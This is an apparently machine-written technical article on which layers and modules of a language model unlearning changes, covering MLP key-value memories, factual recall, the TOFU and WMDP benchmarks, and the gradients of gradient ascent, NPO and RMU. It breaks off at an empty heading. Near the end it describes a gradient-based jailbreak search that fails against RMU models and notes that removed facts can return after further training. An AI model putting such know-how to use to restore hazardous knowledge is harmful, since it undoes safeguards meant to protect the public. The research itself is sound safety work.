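# Which Layers and Modules Language Model Unlearning Changes

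## What is inside a language model layer, and what unlearning does to it

Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model so that a chosen part of its training data stops influencing its behaviour. In large language models the target is usually a set of facts or a skill, such as the details of a private person's life or knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. A developer could delete the data and train the model again, but training a large model from scratch costs too much to repeat for each request. Unlearning methods instead change the finished model's weights, the numbers set during training, usually through a short further round of training. In their survey *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues (2024) trace the demand for unlearning to privacy and copyright law, among other things. They point out that these two set different targets,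 since copyright law protects the wording of a text, while a sensitive fact can harm a person's privacy however it is worded.

Researchers usually judge unlearning by asking the model about the target fact and scoring its answers. A low score shows that the model's behaviour changed, but not which of its several billion weights produced the change or whether those weights encode the fact. To ask those questions precisely, we need to know the parts of a layer.

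### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current large language models are transformers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then replaces each token with its row in the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Every token position now has a vector of *d* numbers (4,096 in many models with seven billion weights). This vector starts the residual stream, a running total that every later part of the network adds to.

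A stack of layers follows, typically 32 in a model of that size. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"; some authors write "feed-forward network"). If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $A^{\ell}$ and $M^{\ell}$ are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks, then

$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + A^{\ell} + M^{\ell}.$$

Layers near the embedding are called "early" and layers near the output "late". Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so changing what an early block adds changes the input to every later block, even if the later blocks' weights stay the same.

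Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between token positions. Each attention block has several heads, and each head uses four matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much the head reads from each position. The head compares the query vector at the current position with the key vectors at that position and the earlier ones, then converts the matches into weights that sum to one. The value matrix determines what the head reads from those positions, and the output matrix writes the weighted mixture back into the residual stream.

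The MLP works on each position separately. In older models such as GPT-2, it has two matrices, one that expands the vector to more dimensions and one that shrinks it back, with a simple nonlinear function in between. Meta's open LLaMA models and many later models use three matrices. A gate matrix and an up matrix each expand the vector. The MLP applies the nonlinear function to the gate matrix's output, multiplies the result by the up matrix's output number by number, and uses a down matrix to bring the product back to *d* dimensions.

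After the last layer, a final normalization rescales the residual stream vector, and the unembedding matrix turns the result into one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Normalization steps also precede the blocks inside each layer.

### The MLP as a key-value memory

By the count of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. The same paper proposed the reading of these blocks that most work on unlearning now takes for granted. In the notation of Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, the output of an MLP block is

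$$M = f(W_K x)\,W_V = m\,W_V.$$

Here $x$ is the block's input and $f$ is the nonlinear function. Each row of $W_K$ is a key, a vector that matches some pattern in the input. The strength of the match gives one number per key, and these numbers form $m$, the MLP coefficients. Each row of $W_V$ is a value vector, and the block's output is the sum of all value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. For three-matrix MLPs, Hong and colleagues treat the gate and up matrices together as the keys and the down matrix as the values. (The keys and values inside attention heads are unrelated, despite the names.)

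An invented example shows why the split matters. Take an MLP with two value vectors, and describe each by its push toward the tokens "basketball" and "football". The first is $v_1 = (3, 0)$ and the second is $v_2 = (0, 1)$. On the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the coefficients are $m = (2, 1)$, so the output is $2 \times (3,0) + 1 \times (0,1) = (6, 1)$ and "basketball" wins. Three different changes reverse the result:

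| What changed | $m$ | $v_1$ | Output $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (6, 1) |
| The first value vector | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| The first key | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| An earlier layer, so that the input no longer matches the first key | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |

The last three rows have the same output on this prompt. Restoring the original coefficients (2, 1) returns the last two rows to (6, 1), but the row with the altered value vector stays at (0, 1). In the last row, this MLP's weights are unchanged.

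Geva and colleagues tested this reading on a 16-layer model. They sampled 160 keys and gave human annotators the 25 training passages that activated each key most. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as phrases ending in a time range or passages about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value vector's top-scoring token matched the actual next word of its key's top passage up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. In the lower layers the rate was close to zero. A layer's output also usually depended on many memories. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 memories, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring token differed from that of every one of its value vectors. So "the value vector that stores the fact" is shorthand for what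 is probably a large group of vectors, each contributing a little.

### How a model recalls a fact

In the usual account of factual recall, a model first gathers information about a subject, then selects the piece needed to answer the prompt. The evidence for this account comes from experiments that interfere with a model while it runs.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which compares three runs of one model. The clean run processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and produces "Seattle". The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which tends to make "Seattle" less likely. The third run adds the same noise but restores the vector from the clean run at a single layer and token position. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried something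 the answer depends on. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which means replacing activations in one run with activations from another run or another model.

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring one vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only an MLP's output at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more in late layers, at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues inferred that middle-layer MLPs retrieve properties of the subject and that attention later copies the result to the final token.

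In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information about a fact reaches the final token of a prompt. On prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", they blocked attention from the final token to chosen earlier tokens, over a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in somewhat earlier layers. The final token therefore seems to receive information about the relation ("is owned by") before information about the subject ("Beats Music").

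To see what the vector over the subject's last token contained, they then passed it through the unembedding and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In upper layers, nearly half of these were words associated with the subject. Setting the outputs of early MLP blocks to zero reduced that share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%. Attention blocks contributed more to the last step, which picks out one attribute. In 68.2% of queries to GPT-2, some attention block wrote the correct answer into the final position as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks.

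Some facts, or parts of them, appear to be stored in attention weights as well as in MLPs. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the attribute.

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts, studied a much narrower task in more detail: which of three sports an athlete plays. The Google DeepMind team behind the series used Pythia 2.8B and 1,500 athletes whose sport the model already gave correctly. They described the computation in three steps:

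1. The first two layers bring the tokens of the name together at its last token.
2. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a representation from which a linear function can read the sport.
3. Attention heads in later layers, one head in layer 16 above all, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onward with a linear readout built from that head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When they also removed attention from layer 2 onward and stopped the lookup at layer 6, accuracy was still 85%, compared with about a third for guessing. Accuracy rose gradually as they included more MLP layers, so even for this one kind of fact, the lookup has no sharp boundary.

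Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) applied this account to unlearning in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They took their names for its two stages, fact lookup and attribute extraction, from Geva, Nanda and their colleagues. In fact lookup, early and middle MLPs add a subject's attributes to the residual stream. Later, in attribute extraction, attention heads and to a lesser extent MLPs carry the requested attribute to the output.

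The two-stage account is a rough approximation, and much of it comes from a few older models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the main experiments on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models fitted the MLP account, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring activations pointed to attention in the earliest layers. Their methods did not fully agree with each other. When they kept those attention outputs in the corrupted state, recall barely fell, and only a blunter intervention that set the outputs to zero confirmed that attention mattered. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up, which fits poorly with a single path from lookup to extraction. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues wrote in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025) that the mechanisms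 of fact storage are still unclear. The two-stage account is more trustworthy for simple facts about named subjects than for, say, a skill in virology.

### The unlearning task

Unlearning aims to remove the influence of one set of training data, the forget set, while keeping the model's behaviour the same on another, the retain set. The original model has learned from both. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes the ideal outcome as a model indistinguishable from one trained on the retain set alone. That second model is the retain model. When training it is feasible, researchers use it as the standard for evaluating the unlearned model.

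Methods differ mainly in what the extra training rewards:

- Output-based losses work on the probabilities the model gives to tokens. Gradient ascent makes the forget-set text less likely, and gradient difference does the same while also training on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced, treats forget-set answers as dispreferred relative to the original model, with a limit on how hard it pushes.
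- Training on refusals teaches the model to give a substitute such as "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. Some versions use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a dispreferred answer.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output tokens alone and pushes the activations at one chosen layer toward a random vector whenever the model processes forget-set text.
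- Restricted updates can go with any of these objectives. The experimenter picks certain layers, modules or individual weights, allows training to change only those, and freezes the rest.

With an output-based loss and no restriction on which weights can change, the gradients determine where the model changes. With restricted updates, the researcher chooses which weights can change. With RMU, the researcher chooses the layer where the method measures its loss and, separately, the weights it updates.

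Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. For one of them, *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from fine-tuning on this dataset, so the experimenter controls exactly what it learns about them. The task is to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. A retain model, which is fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, takes little compute to train. The forget quality score uses a statistical test to compare the unlearned model with the retain model on the probability each assigns to wrong answers relative to a paraphrase of the right one. The model utility score combines performance on the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general world facts. None of the four baseline methods in the original paper unlearned effectively. *Grokked Models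 are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for the field.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests for knowledge that models pick up in ordinary pretraining. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which also introduced RMU, contains 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge close to what is dangerous, while leaving out the most sensitive information. A successful method lowers accuracy on these questions toward the 25% expected from random guessing without lowering accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The method is not trained on the questions themselves, so it has to remove a whole area of knowledge using a sample of related text. Work from 2026, such as *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026), still uses WMDP in this form, usually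 with the open model Zephyr-7B.

A finding about where a model stores TOFU facts may not apply to the knowledge WMDP tests. The model learns TOFU's facts through a few rounds of fine-tuning after it has already been trained. It learns WMDP's during pretraining, from an unknown number of documents, and nobody has a retain model for that knowledge.

### Four meanings of "where"

A claim that unlearning "acts on the late layers" can mean any of four things, and each has its own kind of evidence.

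- Where the weights moved. Subtract the original model's weights from the unlearned model's, matrix by matrix, and see which differences are large.
- Where the activations differ. Run both models on the same text and compare their residual streams, or the outputs of their blocks, layer by layer.
- Which component carries the behavioural effect. Put one original part back into the unlearned model and see whether the forgotten answer returns.
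- Which weights store the fact. This is the hardest to establish, because it depends on an account of recall like the one above and on some way to test it. Researchers who inspect value vectors are asking this question.

In the Michael Jordan example, the value vectors pushing toward "basketball" might sit in the MLP of layer 5. "Jordan" alone does not identify the athlete, so an attention head in layer 1 has to bring "Michael" to the same position before the right keys in layer 5 will match. An unlearning method that trains all the weights could make large changes in layer 30 that don't affect this answer, and a small change to the head in layer 1 that stops it from bringing the first name across, so that the model no longer answers "basketball".

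The weights moved most in layer 30. The activations differ from layer 1 upward, because every later layer receives the altered residual stream. The change to the layer 1 head causes the change in behaviour, since restoring that head brings back the answer "basketball". Restoring the original coefficients in layer 5 would also bring it back, although the weights of layer 5 never changed, so the restoration test can identify more than one location. The value vectors in layer 5 still store the fact, so a little further training that happened to repair the layer 1 head could make the model answer "basketball" again, even if the new training data didn't mention Michael Jordan.

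## What the gradients of output-based losses imply about location

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes gradient ascent and related methods as still the most direct and widely used approach to unlearning in language models. The losses these methods use are defined without reference to any particular layer. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how a small change to each weight in the model would change the loss. We can derive much about this gradient without training a model.

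### The push at the output

Ordinary training lowers $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct next token $y$. Gradient ascent (GA) raises it, which is the same as lowering

$$L_{GA} = \log p_y,$$

averaged over the forget set. Let $z$ be the scores that the unembedding gives to the tokens, $p$ the probabilities after the softmax, and $e_y$ a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The derivative of the ordinary loss with respect to the scores is

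$$\delta = p - e_y.$$

GA moves the scores along $\delta$, the opposite direction from ordinary training. It lowers the correct token's score in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability.

Take the prompt about Michael Jordan again, with a vocabulary of three tokens, and suppose the two wrong answers keep the same ratio to each other throughout:

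| | basketball | football | tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities before unlearning | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| GA's push on the scores | −0.1 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Probabilities late in unlearning | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| GA's push on the scores | −0.9 | +0.54 | +0.36 |

The second push is nine times as large as the first. In ordinary training the push shrinks as the model learns the answer, but in GA it grows as the model forgets the answer. GA also has no natural stopping point, because $\log p_y$ has no lower limit. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that training can always lower it further, either by reducing the correct token's score or by raising the others.

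Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, describe the same growth differently, writing GA's gradient as $\frac{1}{p_y}\nabla p_y$ and blaming the factor $1/p_y$ for the damage GA does to a model. In their run that factor passed $10^{17}$ after about 30 steps. The push does not grow in proportion to it, because the derivative of $p_y$ with respect to the scores is $p_y(e_y - p)$, so $p_y$ cancels and no entry of the push can exceed 1. In the example, the push could grow at most tenfold from its starting size. If the gradients on the weights grow by much more than that, the scores must have become more sensitive to the weights.

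### From the scores back to the layers

Let $h$ be the vector that enters the unembedding and $W$ the unembedding matrix, with one row per token, so that $z = Wh$. For the ordinary loss, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta h^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W^{\top}\delta,$$

and GA reverses both signs. The unembedding gets the whole of $\delta$, while everything before it gets only $W^{\top}\delta$, which has *d* numbers instead of one per token. If "football" and "tennis" had identical rows in $W$, their pushes of 0.06 and 0.04 would merge into a single push of 0.10, and the difference between them would affect no earlier layer.

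Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured this compression in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, and found that 95% to 99% of the length of the gradient at the scores does not pass back through the unembedding. They regard this as a loss of training signal. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, objects that the missing part still trains the unembedding. When Murugan removed that part from the unembedding's updates in a small four-layer model, the validation loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89.

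During unlearning, the unembedding can therefore respond to details of the output that no earlier layer receives. This doesn't imply that 95% of unlearning happens there, because both studies used ordinary training, and the length of a gradient at the scores poorly predicts how far the weights of different layers will move.

From $h$, the gradient passes back through the final normalization and down the residual stream. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, the gradient at $x^{\ell-1}$ equals the gradient at $x^{\ell}$ plus the gradient that comes back through layer $\ell$'s attention and MLP blocks. Even the first layer therefore has a direct route to the output and indirect routes through every later block. This structure does not require the gradient to be largest near the output.

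The output of an MLP block is $M = mW_V$, so the gradient on each value vector is its coefficient in $m$ multiplied by the gradient arriving at the residual stream, summed over positions. A value vector gets no gradient if its coefficient is zero on all the forget-set text, and a large gradient if its coefficient is large, whether it contributes "basketball" or something as general as the grammar of a short answer.

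The gradient is large for weights that could change the answer's probability, and many weights can do that without storing the fact. In the Jordan example, the layer 1 attention head gets a gradient even though the fact is stored in layer 5.

### What NPO changes

NPO keeps GA's direction and adds a brake. Let $r$ be the probability of the whole forget-set answer under the current model, divided by its probability under the original model. The loss and its gradient for one example are

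$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{b}\log(1 + r^{b}), \qquad \nabla L_{NPO} = \frac{2r^{b}}{1 + r^{b}}\,\nabla \log p(\text{answer}),$$

where $b$ is a setting that controls how soon the brake takes hold. The last factor is GA's gradient, so the fraction in front is the only difference.

At the start, $r = 1$ and the fraction is exactly 1, so NPO takes the same first step as GA. If $r$ falls to $e^{-10}$ with $b = 0.1$, then $r^{b} = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and the fraction is about 0.54. Even then, a typical token in a 20-token answer still has about 61% of its original probability. With $b = 1$, the fraction at the same $r$ would be about 0.0001, and training on this example would almost have stopped. As $b$ approaches zero, NPO becomes GA.

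The fraction in NPO's gradient scales an example's gradient equally in every layer, from the unembedding to layer 1. For a given example and set of weights, NPO therefore distributes the gradient across layers exactly as GA does. *CALIBURN* (2026) notes that the fraction also applies to the whole answer, so the gradients from an invented author's name and from the filler words around it are reduced by the same factor.

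NPO's weighting of examples can still affect location indirectly. If one example in a batch has most of its gradient in early layers, giving it less weight shifts the batch's total gradient toward later layers. NPO also changes which weights the model passes through during training. *Negative Preference Optimization* proves, for a simple logistic model, that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only to the logarithm of that number under NPO. So NPO may never reach the late stage in which GA keeps lowering the probability of answers the model no longer gives.

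Gradient difference can more directly change where the model is updated, because the retain set adds its own gradient. The forget and retain gradients can cancel where they oppose each other, and this may happen more in some layers than in others. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that the forget term tends to dominate in practice, which would limit the effect.

### Why a large gradient need not mean a large weight change

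Plain gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate times its gradient, so a map of the gradients would also be a map of the weight changes. Unlearning experiments seldom use it. Wang and colleagues and the TOFU experiments in *Negative Preference Optimization* all used AdamW, a variant of the optimizer that *Adam* (2014) introduced. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $a$ of the gradient and a running average $s$ of the squared gradient. It then changes the weight by

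$$\Delta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat a}{\sqrt{\hat s} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The hats show that both averages have been corrected for starting at zero.

On the first step, $\hat a$ is the gradient $g$ and $\hat s$ is $g^2$, so the weight moves up or down by almost exactly $\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.00001, which is common on TOFU, a weight with a gradient of 0.01 and a weight with a gradient of 0.00001 both move by about 0.00001. On later steps, a weight keeps moving by about $\eta$ if its gradient stays the same from batch to batch, but hardly moves if its gradient keeps changing sign.

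A larger matrix can show a larger total change even when every weight moves by the same amount. If all $N$ weights in a matrix move by $\eta$, the Frobenius norm of the change is $\eta\sqrt{N}$. Each MLP matrix in Llama-2-7B has about 45 million weights and each attention matrix about 17 million, so after Adam's first step the change in an MLP matrix would be about 1.6 times as large as the change in an attention matrix.

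The two matrices at the ends of the model also behave differently. Every token in the vocabulary has some probability, so every row of the unembedding gets some gradient, and Adam can turn even a very small one into a full step. In the embedding matrix, the rows of tokens that never occur in the training text get a gradient of zero. (Some models use one matrix for both purposes, and then this difference disappears.)

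Several other training choices affect where weights move:

- Gradient clipping limits the length of the gradient. In its usual form it measures one length across all modules, as *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) does for a related step, and shrinks every gradient by the same factor. This preserves the proportions between layers. Adam cancels any constant rescaling anyway, so clipping matters mainly when the factor varies from step to step, as it would when GA's gradients suddenly grow.
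- Weight decay pulls every trainable weight slightly toward zero, even where the gradient is zero. At the TOFU settings in *Negative Preference Optimization*, a weight of 0.02 shrinks by 0.000000002 per step, about 5,000 times less than a full Adam step.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices beside each chosen one. *GRACE* (2026), for example, places them only on the query, key, value and output matrices of attention. All changes then fall in attention because the researchers put the trainable weights there.

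The same cancellation applies to NPO's fraction. If the fraction dropped to 0.54 for every example and stayed there, Adam would eventually restore the full step size. Over a short run, however, the drop slows training because $\hat s$ still reflects the larger gradients from the start.

### The G-effect, layer by layer

Wang and colleagues wanted to know how much each part of a model contributes to forgetting and to collateral damage. Their measure, the G-effect, is the dot product of two gradients:

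$$e = \nabla R(D) \cdot \nabla L_u(D_u).$$

$L_u$ is the unlearning loss on the forget set $D_u$, and $R$ is the ordinary prediction loss on some dataset $D$. One small step of plain gradient descent on $L_u$ changes $R$ by about $-\eta e$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $e$ is the G-effect. A negative G-effect therefore means the model gets worse at predicting $D$, which is the aim if $D$ is the forget set but damage if it is other text. The G-effect is a dot product, which is a sum over weights, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each layer.

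For GA on the forget set, $L_u$ is $-R$, so the G-effect equals minus the squared length of the gradient. Each layer's contribution shows how large its gradient is.

Wang and colleagues computed the G-effect for Llama-2-7B while it unlearned 5% of the authors in the TOFU dataset over about 60 steps. They divided the layers into three equal groups and treated the embedding and unembedding separately.

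| Part of the model | Under GA | Under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Negligible | Negligible |
| Early layers | Largest of the three groups | Largest of the three groups |
| Middle and late layers | Much smaller | Smaller |
| Unembedding | Large, and does not settle near zero | Negligible |

Under GA, the total on the forget set reached about −350,000, and most of the effect occurred between steps 20 and 40. The damage to other data was similar or worse. NPO's values were much smaller in magnitude and settled sooner.

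The formulas are consistent with the difference between GA and NPO in the unembedding. *Negative Preference Optimization* analyzes a toy classifier that has already stopped giving the right answer. GA's gradient on the output matrix is then roughly the input vector, and it does not shrink as training continues. Wang and colleagues suggest that GA keeps lowering its unbounded loss by rescaling the unembedding's scores. NPO multiplies the gradient by a fraction that shrinks toward zero once the model stops giving the right answer, so its updates to the unembedding become smaller.

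Wang and colleagues also conclude that unlearning distorts general knowledge in the early layers. Their measurements support only the narrower claim that, near the weights that training passed through, the loss was most sensitive to changes in early layers. An early layer can have a large gradient because many later blocks depend on its output, whatever knowledge it holds.

The G-effect also assumes plain gradient descent, although the experiment used AdamW. Suppose one layer's gradients are ten times as large as another's, and the layers have equally many weights. Under plain descent the first layer contributes 100 times as much to the rise in the forget-set loss, because its weights move ten times as far and each unit of movement counts ten times as much. On Adam's first step both layers move equally far, so it contributes only ten times as much. Early layers probably still matter most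 in this experiment, but by a smaller margin than the G-effect implies. (The paper also varied the layer at which RMU measures its loss, but RMU's gradient starts inside the model, so the derivation above doesn't carry over.)

### Depth profiles in ordinary fine-tuning

By contrast, a common rule of thumb is that fine-tuning mostly changes the layers near the output. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tests how general this pattern is and what causes it. The study uses 240 fine-tuning runs, none of which involved unlearning, on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion weights.

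Billa ran 290 fixed inputs through each model before and after fine-tuning and compared the activations at seven depths. The main measure was the distance that remained after rotating one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible. A line fitted through the seven distances had a positive slope in 189 of 190 runs with standard training, meaning that changes in activations tended to be larger closer to the output.

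Later layers might change more only because they receive larger updates. To test this, Billa added an "equal-step" control. After every optimizer step, it rescaled each layer's update so that its length was one thousandth of the length of that layer's weights, while keeping the update's direction. The results for next-token prediction, the training objective closest to output-based unlearning, were mixed:

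| Model | Slope, standard training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.174 | 0.265 |

Among the small models, the slope held up better in OPT and GPT-2, where the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it. It weakened or vanished in CodeGen and Pythia, where attention and the MLP read the same input. This pattern reversed at the larger size. Billa concludes that the slope has several causes, whose mix depends on the architecture, training objective and model size.

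The control is harder to interpret because the standard runs in the table already gave later layers higher learning rates, with each layer's rate 5% below that of the layer above it. That schedule can't be the whole explanation, since runs with a uniform rate also sloped upward, but it is part of what the control removed.

The other difficulty is that Billa measured activations. Changes in early layers carry through to later ones, so differences in activations can build up with depth even if every layer's weights change by the same proportion. A slope that remains after the control may reflect this build-up, and doesn't necessarily mean that late layers are inherently easier to change.

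For the same reason, Billa's result doesn't contradict the G-effect. If the layers above layer 3 amplify differences in its activations, a small change to layer 3's weights can have a large effect on the loss while barely altering those activations.

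## Representation misdirection: the chosen layer and what follows from it

Unlike the output-based losses, the loss in representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is computed at an intermediate layer, the steering layer $\ell$. The layers above $\ell$ get no gradient, and the researcher chooses which of the remaining layers to train. RMU therefore changes early layers because of how the researcher configures it, and comparing the weights before and after unlearning would mostly recover that configuration. It is more informative to ask which settings work and what happens in the layers whose weights never change.

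### The loss and its settings

Let $h$ be the residual stream vector after layer $\ell$ in the model under training, and $h_0$ the same vector in the original model. Li and colleagues minimize

$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h - c\,u\rVert^2}_{\text{forget term}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h - h_0\rVert^2}_{\text{retain term}},$$

where both terms average over tokens. One run goes as follows:

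1. Draw a random vector with every entry between 0 and 1, and scale it to length 1. This is $u$, which stays fixed throughout training.
2. Run forget-set text through the model up to layer $\ell$, and measure the squared distance from each token's vector to $cu$, the vector of length $c$ in the direction of $u$.
3. Run retain-set text through both models, and measure how far the new vectors have drifted from the original ones.
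4. Multiply the retain term by $\alpha$, add the two terms, and update the weights of layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$.

Training alternates between biosecurity and cybersecurity to unlearn both. The forget sets are research papers for biosecurity and passages from GitHub for cybersecurity, and the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The direction of $u$ is only partly random. All its entries are positive, so two independent draws in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. This similarity probably matters little. An earlier version of the method steered activations toward those of a novice in the subject, and Li and colleagues found that it worked because it made the activations longer. Random vectors of the same length worked equally well.

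Li and colleagues searched over steering layers from the third to the last and settled on fairly early ones:

| Model | $\ell$ | $c$ | $\alpha$ | WMDP biosecurity (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |

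RMU's code numbers layers from 0, so layer 7 is the eighth layer, and training updates the sixth through eighth layers. Yi-34B has 60 layers, so its steering layer is about a quarter of the way up, as in the two 32-layer models. Li and colleagues limited training to three layers because this saves memory and they found it sufficient.

### The matrices that RMU trains

Li and colleagues trained only the MLPs in those three layers, "as those encode knowledge in the model". They took this premise from earlier work and did not test it by training attention instead. According to a footnote in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note by Arditi and Chughtai (2024), the released code updates only the output matrix of each MLP, which holds the value vectors, and leaves the keys frozen. In Zephyr-7B, the three updated matrices have about 59 million weights each, which together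 make up 2.4% of the model.

So RMU does change the vectors in which many researchers think facts are stored, but only because its designers chose them.

The choice also limits what training can do. Layer 5 receives the same input as before and has the same keys, so its MLP coefficients $m$ stay the same on every text. Its output can change only by $m\,\Delta W_V$, where $\Delta W_V$ is the change in its value vectors. To move forget-set text toward $cu$ while leaving Wikipedia alone, training has to find value vectors whose keys match virology papers and seldom match anything in Wikipedia. (Layers 6 and 7 have a little more freedom, since the changes below them alter their inputs and so their coefficients.)

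Keys that respond to virology in general do not distinguish a dangerous protocol from a textbook chapter. This may be why RMU removed too much knowledge from Zephyr-7B in Li and colleagues' tests, including introductory virology and computer security.

A later experiment in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) fits the same explanation. It replaced Wikitext with retain sets closer to the forget sets, such as papers on general biology, and tested a variant of RMU on Zephyr-7B at every steering layer from 3 to 31. At almost every layer, accuracy on the WMDP questions hardly changed. It fell close to chance only at layers 6 and 10, where MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.1% to about 30%.

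### What the later layers receive

Unlearning leaves the weights above the steering layer unchanged but alters the input to those layers. Each later block begins by normalizing the residual stream to a standard length. If the stream is now a vector $cu$ of length 6.5 plus a remainder of length 0.5, the normalized vector is almost the same for every token, and the part that distinguishes tokens shrinks to about 8% of the total. The later layers never received such input during pretraining.

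Dang and colleagues turn this into an argument about the final scores. They assume that in a well-unlearned model the vector at layer $\ell$ is $cu + \varepsilon$ for every token of forget-set text, where $\varepsilon$ is a small error drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\eta$ in every direction. Write $g$ for everything the later layers compute, $J$ for its matrix of derivatives at $cu$, and $W$ for the unembedding. The scores for the next token are then

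$$z = W g(cu + \varepsilon) \approx W g(cu) + W J \varepsilon.$$

The first part is the same for every prompt, and the second is noise with covariance $\eta\, W J J^{\top} W^{\top}$. Neither contains information about the question, so the model produces wrong answers or nonsense.

This result follows almost entirely from the assumption that the vectors for all tokens are identical apart from noise. If they are, the answer is already lost by layer $\ell$, and the formula only describes what happens afterward. Dang and colleagues also suggest that a larger $c$ makes the scores more random, because the variance of $cu$ is $c^2$ times the variance of $u$. But RMU draws $u$ once per training run, so that variance describes differences between runs, not between prompts given to one model.

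Their measurements support the looser claim that RMU models are less confident. They ran 3,260 WMDP questions through Zephyr-7B before and after RMU, generated 30 tokens for each, and recorded the highest score at every step. After RMU, these scores were generally lower and less spread out.

The same assumption explains why some attacks on RMU models fail. One automated attack follows gradients from the output back to the prompt to search for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. If the vector at layer $\ell$ hardly depends on the prompt, those gradients are close to zero. Li and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on the original model within 50 steps, but on the RMU version of Yi-34B it still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps on a cybersecurity prompt.

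### Taking the added vector out again

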